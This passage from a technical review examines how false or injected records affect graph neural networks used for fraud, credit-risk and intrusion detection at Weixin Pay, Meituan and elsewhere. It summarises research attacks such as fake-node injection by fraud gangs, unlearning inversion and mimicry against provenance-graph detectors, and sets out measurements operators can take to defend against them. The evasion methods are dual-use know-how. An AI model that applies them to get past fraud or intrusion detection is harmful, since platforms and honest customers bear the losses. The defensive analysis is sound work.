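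Unlearning can also reveal what the operator removed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Inversion Attacks for Graph Neural Networks*, found that a model becomes less confident about nodes next to a deleted link. Their attack uses this drop in confidence to infer which links were deleted. The attacker needs the model's output probabilities, the nodes' features, part of the current graph and a similar graph for training the attack. *GraphToxin* (2025) tries to reconstruct whole deleted nodes, including their features and links.

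Jain and colleagues found much less leakage when they ran an inversion attack on several unlearning methods. They measured how often the attack ranks a true case above a false one, where a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Most methods scored between 0.50 and 0.54. Cognac scored up to 0.58, which they describe as a hint of leakage, and GNNDelete scored between 0.78 and 0.95. However, they define node deletion as removing nodes from the training set while leaving the links in the graph, so the low scores may not apply to deleted links.

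Goel and colleagues do not require corrective unlearning to keep the removed data secret, since its purpose is to correct the model. That is reasonable for accounts an attacker invented, but a mislabelled account can belong to a real customer whose links may be genuine and private.

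## What this means for deployed systems

The harm a false record does in a deployed system depends on who can write data into the graph, how long the data stay there, and what the operator does with the predictions.

### Where operators use these models

Weixin Pay, the payment service in Tencent's WeChat app, uses a GNN to score users' credit risk. *Empowering Credit Risk Detection in Weixin Pay with Billion-Scale Deep Graph Learning* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes a graph with billions of nodes and edges that changes daily. Some nodes are users and others are risk events, such as a suspicious cash-out, and edges join users to the events they triggered. Users therefore change the graph through their behaviour, but the operator decides what counts as a risk event. The GNN has two layers, so one user's data can reach other users linked to the same event. High-risk users face immediate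 intervention and medium-risk users go on a watchlist, so an honest customer could lose access to credit because of a wrong score.

Meituan, a Chinese e-commerce platform with more than 470 million users, loses about $10 million a year to people who abuse its discounts and cashback offers. In *PromoGuardian*, Li, Han and colleagues (2025) built a GNN to find these people and ran it in production for a week in November 2024. An edge joins two users who bought the same product on the same day and share something else, such as the store or a promotion link. Anyone with an account can create such edges by placing an order. The system searches the previous week's transactions every day. A user whom Meituan wrongly classes as high-risk can lose their account for six months.

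A false record can also affect other accounts when the model isn't a GNN. *GraphFAS* (2026) describes a system that turns transaction networks into features for fraud detection and has run in production for over two years. If one of those features summarises an account's neighbours, an error in a neighbour's record changes the feature, whatever kind of model uses it.

Bahi counts recommendation and traffic forecasting among the mature uses of GNNs. Anyone who clicks or buys can add links to a recommendation graph, whereas sensors and vehicles supply most traffic data, often every few minutes. A single wrong prediction usually does little harm in either case, since it leads to a poor suggestion or a late arrival. In security monitoring, a suspected program adds a link to the graph each time it opens a file. A false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed attack can do far more harm.

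### Fraudsters with mostly honest neighbours

*Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2020), an early study of GNNs for fraud detection, used 45,954 hotel and restaurant reviews from Yelp, which had filtered out 14.5% of them as spam. One of the study's rules linked reviews that gave the same product the same number of stars, and only 5% of a spam review's neighbours under this rule were also spam.

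Dou and colleagues attribute this partly to camouflage, in which fraudsters deliberately connect to honest users. But many of the links come from the paper's own rule for building the graph, which connects a fraudster's five-star review of a popular hotel to every honest five-star review of that hotel, whether or not the fraudster meant to hide.

CARE-GNN, a model by Dou and colleagues, first estimates how suspicious each node looks from its own features. It then averages over only the neighbours whose estimates are closest to the node's own, and during training it adjusts the share of neighbours it keeps for each type of link. They measured the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random fraudulent case above a random honest one. On Yelp, a GCN scored 52.5%, barely better than guessing, and CARE-GNN scored 75.7%. On a graph of Amazon reviewers, the GCN scored 74.3% and CARE-GNN 89.7%.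 However, the part of CARE-GNN that estimates suspicion did about as well on Amazon as the whole network, so the neighbours added little there.

The Meituan data show the opposite problem, in which honest customers have fraudulent neighbours. In a test on recorded transactions, Li and colleagues estimate that their model flagged about 94,400 users, of whom 8,431 were innocent. Each of the ten largest groups of these false positives had shopped at a store where fraud was also taking place. Of these customers, 92% had bought the popular products that fraudsters were targeting, and 79% had made fewer than five purchases.

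The model gives every user the same starting features, so its predictions depend entirely on links. This prevents fraudsters from influencing predictions with false profiles, but it also means that an honest customer's profile can't outweigh suspicious links.

After the GNN flags a user, Meituan decides the penalty using separate rules, based mainly on how often the user buys and how much they spend. When Li and colleagues applied these rules to all 8,431 false positives, only 479 came out as medium-risk. Meituan banned medium-risk users for a month in one fraud case the paper describes, so the rules would prevent most, but not all, of the harm to honest customers.

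### Groups that add false nodes

Fraudsters who work together can add new nodes to protect the ones they already have. *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (Choi, Kim and Whang, 2024) simulates this on Yelp reviews, medical insurance claims and news articles. In the news graph, two articles are neighbours if several of the same Twitter users shared both. The attacker adds new fake articles so that the detector labels the group's existing ones as genuine.

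The attack, MonTi, generates the features and links of all the new nodes together. The attacker knows the graph and some of the labels, and plans the attack using a GCN in place of the real detector. The table shows the percentage of the groups' fraudulent nodes that three specialised fraud detectors missed before and after the attack.

| Detector | News, before | News, after | Reviews, before | Reviews, after | Insurance, before | Insurance, after |
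|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE-GNN | 48.0 | 88.4 | 29.8 | 55.6 | 16.4 | 18.6 |
| PC-GNN | 55.6 | 89.4 | 59.1 | 94.2 | 16.2 | 19.8 |
| GAGA | 21.7 | 41.3 | 28.0 | 29.6 | 15.7 | 27.3 |

CARE-GNN and PC-GNN choose which individual neighbours to use, and the attack easily evaded them on two of the three graphs. GAGA, which sorts neighbours into groups before combining them, was harder to evade on those two graphs but did worst on the insurance claims graph.

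On a real platform, this attack would take more work than adding nodes to a file. A false article in the experiment can have dozens of links, and each link requires several accounts to share both articles. The attack also sets an article's numerical features directly, and those numbers may not match any readable text.

The second obstacle may not matter much. When Choi and colleagues gave the false articles features copied from existing articles, CARE-GNN still missed 78% of the fake news, compared with 89% under the full attack in the same test. The links alone therefore caused most of the damage. Copied features were much less effective against GAGA, which missed 26% of the fake news instead of 44%.

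Large groups gained the most. CARE-GNN's miss rate rose from 48% to 59% for groups with at most ten articles, counting direct neighbours, and from 55% to 99% for groups with more than 1,000. Choi and colleagues conclude that large groups are a particular threat, but they also let larger groups add more false articles, while the smallest could add only one. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of a group's size from the effect of how many false articles it could add.

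### Ordinary activity around a malicious program

Some intrusion detectors turn a computer's activity log into a provenance graph. Its nodes are running programs (processes), files and network connections, and its edges record events, such as a process reading a file. An intruder's process may stand out because it accesses an unusual combination of files.

In a mimicry attack, the intruder surrounds malicious activity with ordinary activity. Suppose a process has eight neighbours, six with a suspicion score of 1 and two with a score of 0, so the mean is 0.75. If the process then opens 1,000 ordinary files that also score 0, the mean falls to 6/1,008, or about 0.006. The sum would stay at 6 and the maximum at 1. The ordinary files also gain a malicious neighbour, which could raise false alarms about them.

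Checking the log for false entries doesn't expose a mimicry attack, because every entry is true. *SoK* (2026), a review of intrusion detection, distinguishes mimicry from deleting or falsifying records, which makes the log differ from what the computer did. It cites a study in which mimicry evaded every graph-based detector tested without changing what the attack accomplished.

Later detectors appear to do better. *ProvAgent* (2026) reports stable detection under a mimicry attack that Goyal, Han and colleagues published in 2023. It notes that the attack had worked well against three older detectors, StreamSpot, Unicorn and ProvDetector. Those systems compare summaries of whole graphs or paths, which added activity can easily change. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) repeated the attack with 1,000 to 5,000 added edges. Its detector, which scores individual nodes and edges, became slightly less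 accurate but still found the malicious activity.

Both papers tested their detectors against an attack designed for earlier detectors. Defences on citation graphs also looked strong until Mujkanovic and colleagues designed attacks for them, so these results may not hold against attacks designed for the new detectors.

All the attacks in these three cases are experiments on recorded data. Li and colleagues do document real fraud on a live platform, where 76% of the fraudsters they detected also bought products that weren't on promotion. These purchases may have been camouflage or ordinary shopping. None of this evidence comes from a live incident in which someone planted records to change a GNN's predictions about other people's accounts. However, operators have little reason to publicise such incidents and may not notice them.

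### What benchmarks leave out

Bahi observes that the architectures at the top of public leaderboards seldom reach deployment. One reason is graph size. Weixin Pay's graph is too large for one processor, so Liu and colleagues split it among eight. Assigning users to those processors at random would cut about seven of every eight links.

The table shows how this affects predictions. "Current" means detecting users who are already fraudulent, and "future" means detecting users who become fraudulent within the next 90 days. KS is the largest gap, in percentage points, between the share of risky users and the share of normal users flagged at the same threshold. XGBoost combines many decision trees and doesn't use the graph.

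| Model | KS, current | KS, future | AUC, current | AUC, future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 48.1 | 23.7 | 80.9 | 66.1 |
| GNN, whole graph | 52.0 | 25.1 | 81.0 | 65.9 |
| GNN, random split | 42.5 | 20.6 | 76.5 | 63.2 |
| GNN, overlapping parts | 53.0 | 26.5 | 81.6 | 65.7 |

The last row is for the system that Weixin Pay deployed. It copies some users into several parts of the graph to restore broken links, and gives priority to users with few connections because this worked better than copying well-connected ones. New accounts also have few connections, so this rule could favour an attacker's accounts. To know how far an error can spread, an operator has to study the graph as the model receives it, after any splitting and copying.

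At Weixin Pay, 88.3% of users have no label, and the operator must wait 90 days to learn whether a prediction about future fraud was right, whereas a benchmark provides the correct labels immediately. During that wait, false accounts could influence many predictions without the operator seeing accuracy fall.

The kind of fraud can also change while the operator waits. *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (Maganti, 2026) re-tested GNNs on Elliptic, a benchmark of Bitcoin transactions in 49 time steps. Late in the test period, the share of fraudulent transactions fell from 11.6% to 0.3%, and the models' scores collapsed. Earlier studies reported one score for the whole period, which hid the collapse.

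Maganti blames the lower fraud rate, but also says that the models caught a smaller share of the remaining fraud. A lower rate alone would make a larger share of the alarms false without changing the share of fraud caught, so the fraudulent transactions had probably changed too.

By default, Meituan's GNN trains on the most recent seven days of transactions, so a false transaction drops out of the training data after a week. A false label can last longer, because Meituan keeps a list of known fraudsters built partly from the output of earlier models.

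Weixin Pay's model stores a vector for each user and combines it with new data at every time step. Correcting a false record therefore doesn't correct the vectors computed while the record was wrong. The operator would have to recompute them from the time the record entered the graph.

**Limits on what users can do.** Most attack budgets count changed edges, but a platform can make edges harder to add. Meituan limited each customer to two packs of a discounted drink. The organiser of one fraud got around this by recruiting 96 users, who placed 183 orders in a week. The limit forced the organiser to involve many more people, which left more evidence in the graph. Li and colleagues expect fraudsters to respond by splitting into smaller groups, which would raise their costs further. Smaller groups might escape detection, since groups of fewer than ten people accounted for 85% of the missed fraudsters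 they identified.

**Other models and human checks.** *Grad* (2025) describes fraud detection at WeChat Pay, which first checks every user against blacklists and rules and blocks any match. The GNN scores only the users who pass, so its cases are harder than those in a benchmark that includes the obvious frauds. Experts who use GraphFAS check that its features are stable before deployment. This check may catch a feature that changes suddenly, but it probably won't catch a handful of false accounts.

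These extra layers also make it harder to tell how good the GNN is. Li and colleagues report 93% precision in production, but they had no independent labels for that week. They counted a flagged user as a fraudster if Meituan's risk rules also rated that user as risky, so the figure measures how often two parts of the same system agree.

### What an operator can measure

**The influence of nodes that outsiders can write to.** If $W$ is the set of these nodes and $I_t(u)$ is node $u$'s share of the total influence on target $t$, then the target's exposure is

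$$E_t = \sum_{u \in W,\; u \neq t} I_t(u)$$

In the two-layer version of the five-node example, suppose A and E are new accounts that anyone could have opened. Together they contribute 25% of the influence on B, 17% on C and 25% on D. An operator could calculate this share for every account and first check those where it is high and a wrong prediction would have serious consequences.

Influence shares describe small changes, so the operator should also test large ones on an offline copy of the graph. The operator replaces the features of writable nodes with other permitted values, adds dummy accounts, and counts how many predictions change for accounts that the test didn't alter. To keep the test realistic, the simulated changes should stay within the platform's limits, such as the number of orders that ten new accounts could place in a day.

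Such tests are practical even on large graphs. Liu and colleagues report that their model takes 2.78 seconds to score a million users. At that rate, scoring all 498 million users in their dataset would take about 23 minutes. One run can also test many nodes, because in a two-layer network, changes at two nodes more than four steps apart can't affect the same prediction.

This shortcut fails if any part of the model combines data from the whole graph. Maganti's experiments probably contain an example. GraphSAGE's F1 score was 0.689 when it trained only on the earlier transactions, but 0.294 when the training graph also included the later, unlabelled ones. Batch normalisation, which rescales every vector using averages over all the nodes in a training batch, is a more likely cause than the later transactions' links, to which Maganti attributes the difference. No links join different time steps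 in the Elliptic dataset, so messages from the later transactions could not reach the labelled ones.

Low-degree nodes are often easier to attack, and Ngo and colleagues point out that the usual way of choosing targets includes too few well-connected nodes. A single average accuracy can therefore make a system look more or less robust than it is. An operator can report accuracy separately by degree, account age and the share of neighbours in the same class.

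In the 30-day live test at Weixin Pay, the new GNN raised the overall KS only from 62.9 to 63.2 compared with the better of two existing models. For inactive users, KS rose from 24.3 to 28.4, while for active users it fell slightly, from 55.6 to 55.1. Inactive users have little data of their own, so the model probably relies more on their neighbours. If so, the users who benefit most from the graph are also the most exposed to errors in it.

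Detection rates for small groups should be interpreted cautiously. One Elliptic time step contains three fraudulent transactions out of 960, so missing one lowers the detection rate by 33 percentage points.

An operator can train a second model that ignores neighbours and uses only each account's own data, with the same labels and dates, then record where the two models disagree. This should find cases like the honest Meituan customers who shopped at the wrong store, because their own purchases looked normal. Disagreement doesn't show which model is right, since a fraudster's own record can also look harmless, and a GNN is useful in exactly those cases. But it gives human reviewers a short list to check before the operator imposes a penalty.

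The second model can also detect cases that the GNN misses. Meituan's existing XGBoost models, which use 239 statistics about each user's purchases, detected fraudsters in small groups that the GNN missed.

The comparison also shows whether using neighbours is worth the risk. At Weixin Pay, the deployed GNN had a higher KS than XGBoost for both current and future fraud, but a slightly lower AUC for future fraud. On Elliptic, a random forest (another method that combines decision trees) achieved an F1 score of 0.821, compared with 0.689 for GraphSAGE.

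In the Elliptic result, 71 of the random forest's 165 features already summarise neighbouring transactions, so its score doesn't prove that neighbours are useless. A plain neural network with the same features scored only 0.549, so the choice of model mattered as much as the links between transactions. To compare models with and without neighbour information, an operator has to remove these summaries from the second model's data.

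Maganti also shuffled the links at random, which raised GraphSAGE's score from 0.290 to 0.380. Deleting all the links raised it to 0.316. Shuffling or deleting links is an easy way to check whether a model learns anything useful from the graph. But the GraphSAGE model in this test was much weaker than the one that scored 0.689, so the real links may still help a well-trained model.

Investigators regularly find that a record was wrong. Each time, the operator can score the graph with the old record and with the corrected one, then count the other accounts whose predictions change. This test uses real errors rather than simulated attacks, and it shows the operator which customers' penalties to review. If the model's weights stay fixed, the count misses any harm the record did during training, so the operator should repeat it after retraining the model without the error.
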